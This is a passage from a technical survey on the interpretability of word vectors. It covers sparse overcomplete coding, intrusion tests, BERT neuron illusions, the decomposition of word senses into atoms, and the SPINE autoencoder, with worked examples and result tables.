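Language models learn by predicting the next word, or token, from all the preceding text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, found that this task also leads to the factorisation of a table, with a row for each word and a column for each context. The table records only whether the word ever follows that context in the training data, not how often. They subtracted each column's average from the table and showed that the model's word and context vectors come to follow the SVD of the result.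 They also showed that training learns directions with larger singular values faster.

They illustrated this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The first direction separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals. Single directions often have no clear meaning, but combinations of signs along several directions do. The sign along one direction picks out animals, the signs along two pick out mammals, and the signs along three pick out cats. Korchinski's independent attributes leave out nested groups like these. The analysis treats every context vector as freely adjustable and assumes at least as many coordinates as words in the vocabulary, far more than practical language models have.

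Experiments in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggest that transformers learn to solve analogies late. Models trained on an artificial task first learned individual facts, then learned to combine them, and only then solved analogies. This last stage came after the embeddings of matching entities from different categories had moved into alignment. Success at analogies depended heavily on training settings, and larger models were not consistently better.

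Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a network that sees red and blue squares and circles, which has the same structure as royalty and gender. They tracked the cosine between the offset from circle to square among red shapes and the same offset among blue ones. It depends only on ν, the eigenvalue of the product direction (here, shape times colour) divided by that of the shape direction:

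cosine = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

For gender in the raw ratios above, ν is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, which gives the same 0.25 as before. At the end of training in a two-layer linear network, ν is the geometric mean of its values in the input data and in the target outputs. The offsets become exactly parallel only if the inputs or the targets contain no product direction. Ordinary category labels meet this condition, which is why earlier theories predicted perfect alignment. However, in a deep image network that Yang and colleagues trained, the cosine between offsets rose and fell before levelling off well below 1.

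In Yang and colleagues' theory, adding layers made the offsets more parallel, while non-linear functions made them less so. Both ReLU, which sets negative values to zero as PPMI does, and a smoother function had this effect. Yang and colleagues also found that non-linear functions made offsets less parallel in Gemma 4, a language model, and DINOv3, an image model. When they bypassed these functions, the offsets became more parallel, and classifiers trained to recognise a concept in one context worked better in another.

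## Sparse overcomplete word vectors (Faruqui, Tsvetkov, Yogatama, Dyer and Smith, 2015)

Offsets between dense word vectors can carry meaning even though the individual coordinates do not. Three years after NNSE, Faruqui and colleagues, another group at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to changing the coordinates. They wanted a method that could convert any existing set of dense vectors into a form closer to the way linguists describe word meaning.

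Linguists mostly describe words by classes and relations. A verb belongs to a group of verbs that behave alike, a noun falls under a broad category such as food, and a dog is a kind of animal. A word either belongs to a class or it doesn't. Much of the language software of 2015 also relied on such yes-or-no features, partly because they helped developers trace errors. But experts have to compile the classes by hand, which is expensive. Faruqui and colleagues computed long vectors made up mostly of zeros from dense word vectors, without using a dictionary or other outside resource. In a second version, they changed every nonzero value to 1.

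### The objective

The method looks for the atoms and weights that minimise

Σ_i ( ‖x_i − Σ_k a_ik d_k‖² + λ Σ_k |a_ik| ) + τ Σ_k ‖d_k‖²

The symbols mean the same as in the NNSE objective, and the first two terms are again the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The last term penalizes long atoms and replaces NNSE's fixed limit on their length. Faruqui and colleagues set τ to 0.00001, which kept atom lengths close to 1 for GloVe. Their basic version also allows negative weights, and unlike the NNSE vectors of 2012, the new vectors are always overcomplete.

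Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, with weights that add up to 2. It is also about 1.41 times the third atom, so the penalty is smaller for the single atom, as in the earlier example. The penalty also shrinks the weights, because a smaller weight can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the squared error. With λ at 0.5, the best weight for the third atom is 1.16 instead of 1.41, and the squared error plus the penalty is 0.64. The best mixture of the other two gives each a weight of 0.75, for a total of 0.88.

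The vector (1, 0) still uses only the first atom, because building it from the other two would require 1.41 times one minus 1 times the other. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) therefore each get their own coordinate, although the original space has only two coordinates.

Ordinary gradient methods tend to leave many weights close to zero without ever reaching it. Faruqui and colleagues used a variant of Adagrad that keeps, for each weight, the average gradient ḡ of the reconstruction error over all updates so far. It then applies this rule:

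a = 0 if |ḡ| ≤ λ; otherwise a = −sign(ḡ) × (ηt / √G) × (|ḡ| − λ)

Here t is the number of updates, η sets the step size, and G is the sum of the squared gradients. An average gradient of −0.3 means that raising the atom's weight slightly would reduce the error by 0.3 times the increase. If λ is 0.5, the penalty would rise by 0.5 times the increase, which is more than the error would fall, so the weight becomes exactly zero. If the average gradient is −0.8, the error would fall by more than the penalty would rise, so the weight is positive.

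The non-negative version also sets a weight to zero if the rule would make it negative. The printed formula for this version restricts both the weights and the atoms to non-negative values, but Faruqui and colleagues write that they constrained only the weights. Their description is more plausible than the formula because the dense vectors, like NNSE's input, contain negative numbers.

### Binary vectors

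Searching directly for the best vectors of zeros and ones is impractical because, with 100,000 words and 1,000 atoms, it would involve 100 million interdependent yes-or-no choices. Faruqui and colleagues instead computed the non-negative vectors and replaced every positive weight with 1. In the example, (1, 1) and (2, 2) both become (0, 0, 1), so the binary vector shows which atoms a word uses but not how strongly. The software doesn't adjust the atoms afterwards, so the binary vectors may not rebuild the dense ones well.

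To illustrate the result, Faruqui and colleagues sorted words into 100 clusters using GloVe's binary vectors and listed the most frequent words in a few clusters picked at random. One contains *series, tv, appearances* and *episodes*, another *dress, shirt, ivory, shirts* and *pants*, and a third *hot, fresh, fish, 1/2, wine* and *salt*. These look more like topics than linguistic classes. *Ivory* is common in text about clothes and *1/2* in text about cooking, though neither names a garment or a food. NNSE's coordinates for *motorbike* also looked topical.

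### Four sets of vectors and seven tasks

Faruqui and colleagues started from four published sets of word vectors: GloVe, skip-gram, Global Context and Multilingual. Global Context comes from a neural model that also uses the surrounding document, and Multilingual adjusts SVD vectors to bring out what words share with their translations. For each set, they tried three values of λ and gave the new vectors 10 or 20 times as many dimensions. They kept the settings that did best on one word-similarity test while leaving at least 90% of the entries at zero. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

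| Input | Training text, in words | Coordinates before | Coordinates after | Zeros | Active per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 6 billion | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | about 270 |
| Skip-gram | 100 billion | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | about 240 |
| Global Context | 1 billion | 50 | 500 | 98% | about 10 |
| Multilingual | 360 million | 48 | 960 | 93% | about 67 |

The sparse GloVe vector of an average word has about 270 non-zero values, nearly as many as the 300 in the dense vector, so it is sparse only relative to its length. NNSE's longest vectors had only 51 non-zero values per word.

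Seven other tasks measured the quality of the vectors. SimLex-999 compares the cosines between words with people's similarity ratings. In the other six, a linear classifier (logistic regression) learns to label text from the vectors:

- whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- which of six types a question belongs to, such as questions about places or people
- which of two related newsgroups a message comes from, in three separate tests
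- whether the first two or the last two words of a three-word phrase belong together, as in *blood pressure medicine* and *local phone company*

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SimLex, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Input | All tasks, dense | All tasks, sparse | All tasks, binary | SimLex, dense | SimLex, sparse | SimLex, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
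| GloVe | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| Skip-gram | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 43.6 | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| Global Context | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 18.7 |
| Multilingual | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| Average | 71.0 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 | 32.5 |

Sparse vectors beat the dense ones on all six classification tasks with all four inputs. They did worse only on SimLex, by 1.9 points for skip-gram and 0.6 for Multilingual. The binary vectors did slightly better on average than the sparse ones, though not for GloVe. So for these tasks, knowing which atoms a word uses was about as useful as knowing the exact weights.

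### Does the length alone help?

On average, sparse vectors added 4.9 points on the classification tasks but less than half a point on SimLex. SimLex uses only cosines, while the other tasks train a classifier with one weight per coordinate, so longer vectors give the classifier more weights to adjust.

In most of the tasks, the software averages the vectors of all the words in a text and multiplies the average by the classifier's weights. This is equivalent to giving each word a score and averaging the scores. In the example with three atoms, the original two coordinates force the score of a word at (1, 1) to be the sum of the scores of the words at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sparse vectors give the three words separate coordinates, so the classifier can score them independently. Consistent with this, the shortest input vectors had the largest classification gains, about eight points for Multilingual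 and six for Global Context, compared with four for GloVe and two for skip-gram. However, the short vectors also started with the lowest scores, so they had more room to improve.

Faruqui and colleagues compared their vectors with two simpler transformations. One replaces positive numbers with 1 and all others with 0. The other, from a 2014 study, replaces large positive numbers with 1, large negative numbers with −1, and the rest with 0. These averaged 69.0 and 69.8, below the 71.0 of the original dense vectors, so adding zeros doesn't help by itself. But because both transformations keep the original length, they can't separate the effect of length from that of sparse coding. Faruqui and colleagues also varied the length of the sparse GloVe vectors from 1 to 20 times the original. The average score rose until the vectors were 10 times the original length, then began to fall. Length evidently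 matters, but this comparison doesn't show whether 3,000 coordinates produced in some other way would have worked as well.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested something close to the missing control. They multiplied 300-coordinate word vectors by a random matrix to get 4,096 coordinates, combined the vectors in each sentence and trained a logistic regression on the result. Accuracy on the question-type task rose from 81.5% to 88.8%, a bigger gain than the 5.3 points sparse coding had added for GloVe. On the film reviews it rose from 80.0% to 81.8%, about half of sparse coding's 3.7-point gain. Wieting and Kiela warned that longer inputs give a classifier more parameters and therefore an unfair advantage. They also tuned how the word vectors were combined, and their set-up differed from the 2015 study in other ways, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, part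 of the improvement Faruqui and colleagues reported probably came from having more coordinates rather than from the particular atoms.

Another follow-up, Berend's *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (2016), supports the idea behind the binary vectors. Berend kept only the position and sign of each non-zero weight and used them to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. With 64-coordinate input vectors, the features became more useful as the number of atoms grew from 256, but the benefit levelled off at 1,024. Accuracy averaged 94.4% over 12 languages and hardly depended on λ unless more than 99.5% of the weights were zero.

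### What happens to the offsets

Sparse coding makes offsets harder to use. Andrews (2015), in *Compressing Word Embeddings*, converted 300-coordinate GloVe vectors into 1,024 non-negative coordinates, about 7% of them active. The new vectors did about as well as the old ones on a large similarity test (69.5 against 69.1), but accuracy on the Google analogy questions with the additive search fell from 67.1% to 52.5%. A sparser version, with 4,096 coordinates and 1.5% of them active, reached only 37.6% on the analogy questions.

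When Andrews used the atoms to rebuild dense vectors from either version, accuracy on the analogies went back up to about 62%, so the information was still there. Andrews attributed the drop to the negative entries that subtraction produces, which are also a problem for PPMI count vectors. Sparse coding is also nonlinear, so two pairs of words with the same offset in the dense space can use different atoms and end up with different offsets. In Andrews's experiment, at least, making the coordinates easier to interpret made vector arithmetic less accurate.

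### The intrusion test and two inconsistencies

Faruqui and colleagues took the 25 coordinates with the highest variance from each of the four dense and four sparse sets, which gave 100 questions for each kind of vector. Each question showed the four top words of a coordinate and an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that coordinate's ranking that was in the top 10% on some other coordinate. Three judges answered all the questions.

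| Vectors | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average accuracy | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 61% | 53% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| Sparse | 71% | 70% | 72% | 71% | 77% |

In the table Faruqui and colleagues give, the judges' accuracy rose from 57% to 71% and the agreement between them rose from 70% to 77%. Their discussion mistakenly presents the accuracy figures as agreement. The table is right, because the three judges' scores average to 57% and 71%.

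All three judges did better with the sparse vectors, but at 71% accuracy, many coordinates are still unclear. The paper's sample question is *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity*, with *identity* as the intruder. It is the only one of the five words that can't be an adjective, so grammar alone may reveal the intruder, as in some of NNSE's questions. One of the highest-variance sparse coordinates for Global Context has the top words *fracture, breathing, wound, tissue* and *relief*, which clearly suggest medicine. Another has *stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride* and *coach*, which are harder to connect.

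The paper is also inconsistent about how sparse these vectors are. Faruqui and colleagues plotted the sparse Global Context vectors of three animal words and three city names, and reported that the animal words have 102 active coordinates in common. But if 98% of 500 coordinates are zero, the average word has only 10 active ones, while each animal word would have at least 102. Even if 102 is the number of coordinates active in at least one of the three words, they would average at least 34 each.

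Both figures can be true if the 98% is an average over the whole vocabulary and animal words are unusual. In that case, at most a tenth of all words could have 102 active coordinates. Or the plot may come from vectors trained with a different λ, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. The paper doesn't include enough detail to tell, so the 98% may be a poor indication of how many coordinates a familiar word uses.

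### What the intrusion test leaves out

As with NNSE, the test covers only the top of each ranking. The average sparse GloVe coordinate is active for 9% of the vocabulary, but a judge sees only four words. Because the basic version allows negative weights, a coordinate also has a negative end, which the test ignores. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) tested the two ends of each coordinate separately, using vectors from another method, and found that people could usually interpret only one end.

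The 25 coordinates with the highest variance are also not a random sample of the 3,000, so they may be easier or harder to interpret than the rest. *SPINE* (2017) retested sparse overcomplete vectors on 300 coordinates drawn at random. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objected that each question gives only a yes-or-no answer. It proposed measuring how closely the words at either end of a coordinate match known categories, which gives a graded score but requires a list of categories.

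The 57% accuracy for dense vectors is well above the 20% expected from guessing, even though the axes of a dense embedding are largely arbitrary. People can apparently find some coherence among the words at the end of almost any direction. This may be because related words lie close together, so the words farthest out in one direction can be neighbours. The 14-point difference between the two kinds of vector is therefore a fairer measure of what sparse coding added than the 71% for sparse vectors.

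### Misleading top examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a more serious version of this problem in BERT, a language model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. For each of four collections of text, they listed the sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described events with their dates, and those from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Each list suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the meanings are unrelated.

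To see how common this was, they had two annotators look for a shared pattern in lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether a list was random. Both found one in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions, and only 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. The neurons therefore looked meaningful, but no more so than random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three reasons. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the extreme sentences in a given direction differ between collections. Similar sentences lie close together, so those at the extreme often have something in common. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. They advised researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. They didn't rule out meaningful directions, since the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily along the same neuron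 in all four collections. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead attributes the conflicting lists to neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

A coordinate of a word vector ranks a fixed vocabulary, so its top words don't depend on which sentences a researcher samples. The other two reasons apply to word vectors too.

### Testing the whole range, and testing for use

Later studies of language models changed the test. Many of them examine sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's internal vectors into sparse ones, much as sparse coding does with word vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) observed that many neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples but not in their weaker activations, so they scored examples from the whole range. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*,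 Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions based on top examples are often precise but don't cover many of the weaker ones. Sampling from the full range can make a description too broad to be useful.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, rebuilt the intrusion test along these lines. They divided each coordinate's activations into ten bands by strength, picked a band at random and showed judges four short passages from it and one that didn't activate the coordinate. On 56 coordinates from a small language model, human judges found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the strongest bands, so a test limited to top examples would have overstated accuracy on these coordinates by about 13 points. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, but a language model's scores on the same task correlated with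 theirs at 0.84.

The original form of the test is also still in use. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto standard for word embeddings, and *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapts it to a protein model.

No version of the intrusion test shows whether a model uses the coordinate. To find that out, researchers have to change the coordinate's value and see how the output changes. When Bricken and colleagues set a coordinate that responds to Arabic script to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Paulo and colleagues found a coordinate that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. Such a coordinate could easily fail an intrusion test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that responding to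 a coherent set of inputs and having a single effect in the model are different criteria, and that a unit can meet only one of them. With the 2015 vectors, one could remove a coordinate and check which of the classifier's answers change. Faruqui and colleagues hoped that readable features would help developers analyse errors, but they didn't run such a test.

Even on newer measures of interpretability, partly random models can score almost as well as trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The equivalent control for word vectors would fix 3,000 random atoms and learn only the weights. The 2015 study has no such comparison, so its 14-point gain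 may be due as much to having a few active coordinates out of many as to the learned atoms.

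## Word senses as sums of atoms (Arora, Li, Liang, Ma and Risteski, 2016 to 2018)

*Tie* can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but an embedding gives it only one vector. Some researchers dealt with this by learning a separate vector for each sense, usually after clustering the passages in which the word occurs. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the single vector already contains the senses, as a weighted sum:

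v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3 + …

Here v_tie1 is the vector that training would have produced if someone had replaced *tie* with a separate word, *tie1*, wherever it meant clothing in the corpus. The vectors for the other senses are defined in the same way. None of the weights is negative.

### Merging two words into one

Labelling the senses in a whole corpus by hand would take too long, so Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They picked pairs of words at random, replaced every occurrence of either word with a single new token, and trained a vector for that token. If the pair were *banana* and *treaty*, the new token would have exactly two senses, and the original training would already have produced a vector for each. The table gives the average cosine between the vector that the claim predicts and the trained vector. Squared-norm vectors come from the group's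 own method, which resembles GloVe.

| Vectors | 10 pairs merged | 1,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Squared-norm | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The prediction is good for GloVe until the merging affects 60,000 words. But random pairs are an easy case, because the two words rarely share contexts. The senses of a real word are often related and can share contexts, as with *lamb* the animal and *lamb* the food.

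### A word's vector and its contexts

To prove the claim, Arora and colleagues changed their random-walk model, in which the most likely words are those whose vectors point towards the current topic vector. The original model kept the topic vector on a sphere, so its length was fixed. The new model draws a topic vector for each window of text from a Gaussian distribution, which can spread further in some directions than in others.

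Their first theorem relates a word's vector to the windows of text that contain the word. Averaging the word vectors within each window, and then averaging the results over all the windows, gives a single vector. Multiplying that vector by a matrix A, which is the same for every word, gives approximately the word's own vector.

In the original model, A would leave every vector unchanged, but in real data the average cosine between the context averages and the GloVe vectors was only about 0.58. Fitting A on two-thirds of the words raised the cosine for the rest to between 0.94 and 0.96. Frequent words were given less weight in the averages. The fitted matrix mainly shrinks directions associated with words such as *with*, *as* and *the*. For one cluster of passages about *access*, the words nearest to the average were *and, a, to* and *the*. After multiplication by A, they were *access, accessible,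 allowing* and *provide*.

The sum of senses follows from this theorem. If 90% of the windows around *tie* concern clothing and 10% concern matches, the overall average is 0.9 times the clothing average plus 0.1 times the match average. Multiplying by a matrix preserves such sums, so the same weights apply to the sense vectors. For two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, they are

α = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) and β = f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)

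The proof assumes that the word vectors are spread fairly evenly in all directions, which Mimno and Thompson had disputed for skip-gram.

### How much weight a rare sense gets

These weights come from the final version of the paper, published in 2018. The first version, from 2016, had a different formula, which is much kinder to rare senses. If the first sense is r times as common as the second, the weights are

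1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r) and 1 − c₂ log(1 + r)

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The logarithm comes from PMI. When a common word and a rare one merge, the new word is 1 + r times as frequent as the rare one was. A context that only the rare word had still occurs with the new word just as often as before, so its PMI falls by log(1 + r). With r = 9, the ratio inside the logarithm becomes ten times smaller, but the PMI falls by only 2.3.

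The table compares the two formulas, with both constants set to 0.1 for illustration.

| Share of each sense | Weights, 2018 formula | Weights, 2016 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.93 and 0.93 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.99 and 0.77 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 and 0.54 |

The 2016 derivation leaves out contexts that the two words share. Its simple formula is expected to hold only while r is less than roughly the number of coordinates.

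A later study with real senses suggests that the weights of the senses in a word's vector lie between equal and proportional to frequency. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used Wikipedia links to label nouns with 34 classes, so that *apple* counts as a food in one sentence and an organisation in another. They trained an ordinary vector for each word and a separate vector for each of its classes. They then summed the class vectors, once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to frequency, and trained classifiers to identify all of a word's classes from each kind of vector.

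With 300-coordinate skip-gram vectors, the best classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.832 for equal weights, 0.787 for ordinary vectors and 0.752 for proportional weights. If the 2018 formula were exact, ordinary vectors should have done no better than the proportional sums. But the experiment measured how easily a classifier can find the classes, which is only indirect evidence of how training weights them.

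Rare senses were still hard to find in ordinary vectors, and the classifier recognised far fewer of the classes that made up less than 30% of a word's occurrences. This did little harm in five practical tasks, where sums that weighted senses by frequency did at least as well as sums that weighted them equally. For example, equal weighting led the software to label an ordinary Friday as a location, because *Friday* is occasionally the name of a mountain.

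### From one word to 2,000 atoms

Knowing that a vector is a sum of sense vectors isn't enough to recover them. The vector (2, 2) is (2, 0) plus (0, 2), but it is also (1, 2) plus (1, 0), and infinitely many other pairs have the same sum. The vector for *tie* alone therefore doesn't determine its sense vectors, even if the weights are known.

Arora and colleagues therefore used the rest of the vocabulary. *Shoe* and *jacket* also occur in text about clothing, so a direction that represents this topic should lie close to all three words and can represent the clothing sense of *tie*. They looked for one set of atoms that would rebuild all the word vectors with as little squared error as possible, using at most five atoms per word. They used about 2,000 atoms, which they called atoms of discourse. If each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 used five atoms, each atom would be used for 125 words on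 average, so an atom that suited only *tie* would be a poor use of one of the 2,000.

This is sparse coding with a fixed limit on active coordinates instead of a penalty. The limit is strict compared with the sparse GloVe vectors of Faruqui and colleagues, which had about 270 active coordinates per word.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to illustrate why such a limit helps. In their example, red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red made of one-third red has the same vector as a salmon made of one part red and two-thirds each of green and blue. If each colour can use at most two of the three directions, in non-negative amounts, every vector represents only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. The problem is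 harder for word vectors because the software also has to learn the directions.

These are the five atoms for *tie*, with some of the words nearest to each:

- *trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt*
- *season, teams, winning, league*
- *scoreline, goalless, equaliser, replay*
- *wires, cables, wiring, electrical*
- *operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto*

The first atom corresponds to the clothing sense, while the sense of a drawn match is split between two atoms, one about leagues and one about scores. Arora and colleagues noted that the last atom or two are often mistakes, as they are here. The atoms represent topics, as many of NNSE's coordinates for *motorbike* do, and a topic corresponds to a sense only when a word's senses belong to different topics.

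### The police lineup

The researchers tested how well the atoms capture senses with what they called a police lineup. They collected 200 ambiguous words and described each sense by eight related words taken from online definitions and example sentences. For the tool or weapon sense of *axe*, these were *handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle* and *chop*. The software was given a word and 20 descriptions, some for that word's senses and the rest for senses of other words, and had to pick out the ones that belonged to that word.

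When it picked four descriptions per word, 63% of its choices were correct and it found 70% of the true senses. In the final version, these figures were 65% and 75%. Human participants were told that a word has 3.5 senses on average. With that average, picking four at random would be correct about 18% of the time and find 20% of the senses.

The software did about as well as non-native speakers who had learned or used English for seven to ten years, but worse than native speakers. All the participants were graduate students in science or engineering at American universities.

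The atoms may account for only part of this result. The software ranked each description by adding its similarity to an atom and its similarity to the word itself. *Handle*, *wood* and *chop* are close to *axe* itself, so a method without atoms could also have identified some of the senses.

In the first version of the paper, atoms built from GloVe vectors did almost as well as those built from the group's own vectors, while those from word2vec's CBOW scored 2.3 points lower on precision and 4.9 lower on recall. NNSE with 300 coordinates scored 23 points lower on both. Its coordinates had done very well in the intrusion test, so a method can produce coherent groups of words without separating a word's senses well. However, NNSE's having only 300 coordinates, compared with 2,000 atoms, may partly explain its lower scores.

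Three programs that find senses by clustering a graph of related words did little better than chance on the lineup. For *abstract*, one of their clusters was *dog, dogs, breed*. The lineup was a poor test of these programs because they were designed to group web search results. Such a cluster does no harm there, since a search for *abstract* wouldn't return pages about dogs.

The final version added standard tests, including word-sense induction, in which software sorts passages containing a word by the sense it has in each. The results were competitive with methods that learn a separate vector per sense. The comparison included K-Grassmeans, a clustering method that Mu et al. (2017) introduced in *Geometry of Polysemy*. These results suggest that one vector per word retains much of the information about senses, but they don't show that atoms sort passages better than the other methods do.

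### Too few atoms, and too coarse

The researchers have to choose the number of atoms and the limit of five per word in advance. Because the limit is the same for every word, a word with one meaning can also receive five atoms, so the number of active atoms doesn't show how many senses a word has. The method also worked better for nouns than for other parts of speech. Arora and colleagues suggested recovering missing senses by showing a person the 20 atoms closest to a word instead of relying on the five that the software selects.

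In *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) used the atoms to help build French and Russian versions of WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. They found that 2,000 atoms are few compared with the number of senses in WordNet, but that adding more doesn't solve the problem because the atoms become repetitive beyond a few thousand.

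To fix this, they looked for a small group of words close to one another, to the target word and to one of its atoms. For *fox*, this separated the television station Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. A general atom about the media would probably not separate them.

### What the sums explain

Arora and colleagues proposed a reason why a dense vector should break down into a few coherent parts, which a good score on the intrusion test doesn't explain. A word's vector reflects the average of its contexts, those contexts come from a limited number of topics, and other words share the same topics. If so, the sparse structure exists before anyone applies sparse coding. Sparse weights alone wouldn't show this, because sparse coding produces them for almost any input.

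The evidence that a word's vector is a sum of its sense vectors is stronger than the evidence that shared atoms can replace those sense vectors. The theorem and the experiment with artificial words support the first claim, while the second is supported by a plausible argument and the lineup results.

Later researchers cite the work mainly for this explanation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a large language model, credits it as an early source of the modern idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has coordinates by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite *tie* as evidence that superposition occurs in practice. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) place the atoms in a line of research that runs from early word vectors to sparse autoencoders. They summarise the lineup result as increased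 interpretability, but the lineup tests whether software can recover senses, not whether people can interpret the atoms.

*Tie* is weaker evidence of superposition than these citations suggest. Its senses share a vector because they share a spelling, and they would share one no matter how many coordinates it had. Even Levy and Goldberg's count vectors, which have about 758,000 coordinates, combine all the senses of a word. The dictionary is a closer parallel to superposition because it fits 2,000 atoms into a space with far fewer coordinates.

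Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that the same confusion affects research on language models. If a neuron responds to both the financial and the river sense of *bank*, researchers may conclude that it stores two unrelated concepts, when it may respond only to the word. They measured how similar neuron activity was between sentences that used the same word in different senses, and between sentences that used different words with the same sense. In all nine models, activity was more similar when the word was the same. In the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same sense.

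In sparse autoencoders for two small models, 18% to 36% of the features active for ambiguous words still failed to distinguish the words' senses. For one of the models, an autoencoder with four times as many features gave almost the same result. One feature responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including *foot*, *church* and *dance*, although it was automatically labeled as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs.

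## Later decompositions of word vectors: autoencoders, shared factors and rotations (2017 to 2023)

Faruqui's sparse vectors and the atoms for *tie* both require a separate search for each word's best weights, even after the dictionary is finished. Neither method shows what makes a coordinate readable, because each changes the number of coordinates, the number of zeros and the axes at once. Later studies replaced the search with a single calculation, used the atoms to decompose offsets, and tested how much a better choice of axes improves readability by itself.

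### One pass through an autoencoder

In *SPINE*, Subramanian and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that computes all of a word's weights at once and then rebuilds the word's vector from them. The first half, the encoder, has a learned direction e_k and a constant b_k for each new coordinate:

a_k = clip(e_k · x + b_k)

Clipping sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The second half, the decoder, adds up atoms as sparse coding does, then adds one constant vector to produce the rebuilt vector x̂.

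Training adjusts the directions, atoms and constants together. After training, converting a 300-coordinate vector into 1,000 new coordinates takes one multiplication by a matrix of 300,000 numbers and requires no search.

The drawback is that the encoder computes each weight independently of the others. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) again. The vector (3, 4) can be written using only the third atom and (0, 4) using only the second, yet both have a dot product of 4 with the second atom. If the encoder used the atoms as its directions, no constant could make the second atom's weight zero for (3, 4) and positive for (0, 4). SPINE's encoder learns its own directions, so it can separate the two vectors. For example, the direction (−1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with (3, 4) and 4 with (0, 4), so adding a constant of −1 gives 0 for the first and 3 for the second. But the encoder has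 to use the same directions for the whole vocabulary, and its weights can still be worse than those a search would find.

Using a one-pass encoder instead of an iterative search doesn't seem to make coordinates harder to interpret. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared one-pass encoders with a 100-step search on language-model activations. A language model described 500 random features per method, then used each description to predict when the feature was active. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for the search and the simpler encoder, and 0.83 for an encoder with an extra layer.

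### SPINE's three loss terms

Training minimises the sum of three terms, where ā_k is the average of coordinate k over the vocabulary:

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ_k max(0, ā_k − 0.15)² + average of Σ_k a_k(1 − a_k)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises any coordinate whose average exceeds 0.15, which stops a coordinate from being active for most words. A coordinate could still satisfy this term by taking the value 0.15 for every word. The third term discourages this by pushing each value towards 0 or 1, the only values at which the term is zero. In a vocabulary of 20 words, a coordinate at 0.15 for every word adds 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13 to the loss, while one at 1 for three words and 0 for the other 17 has the same average but adds nothing. In tests, the third term made the GloVe version 22% sparser and the word2vec version 67% sparser at a similar reconstruction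 error.

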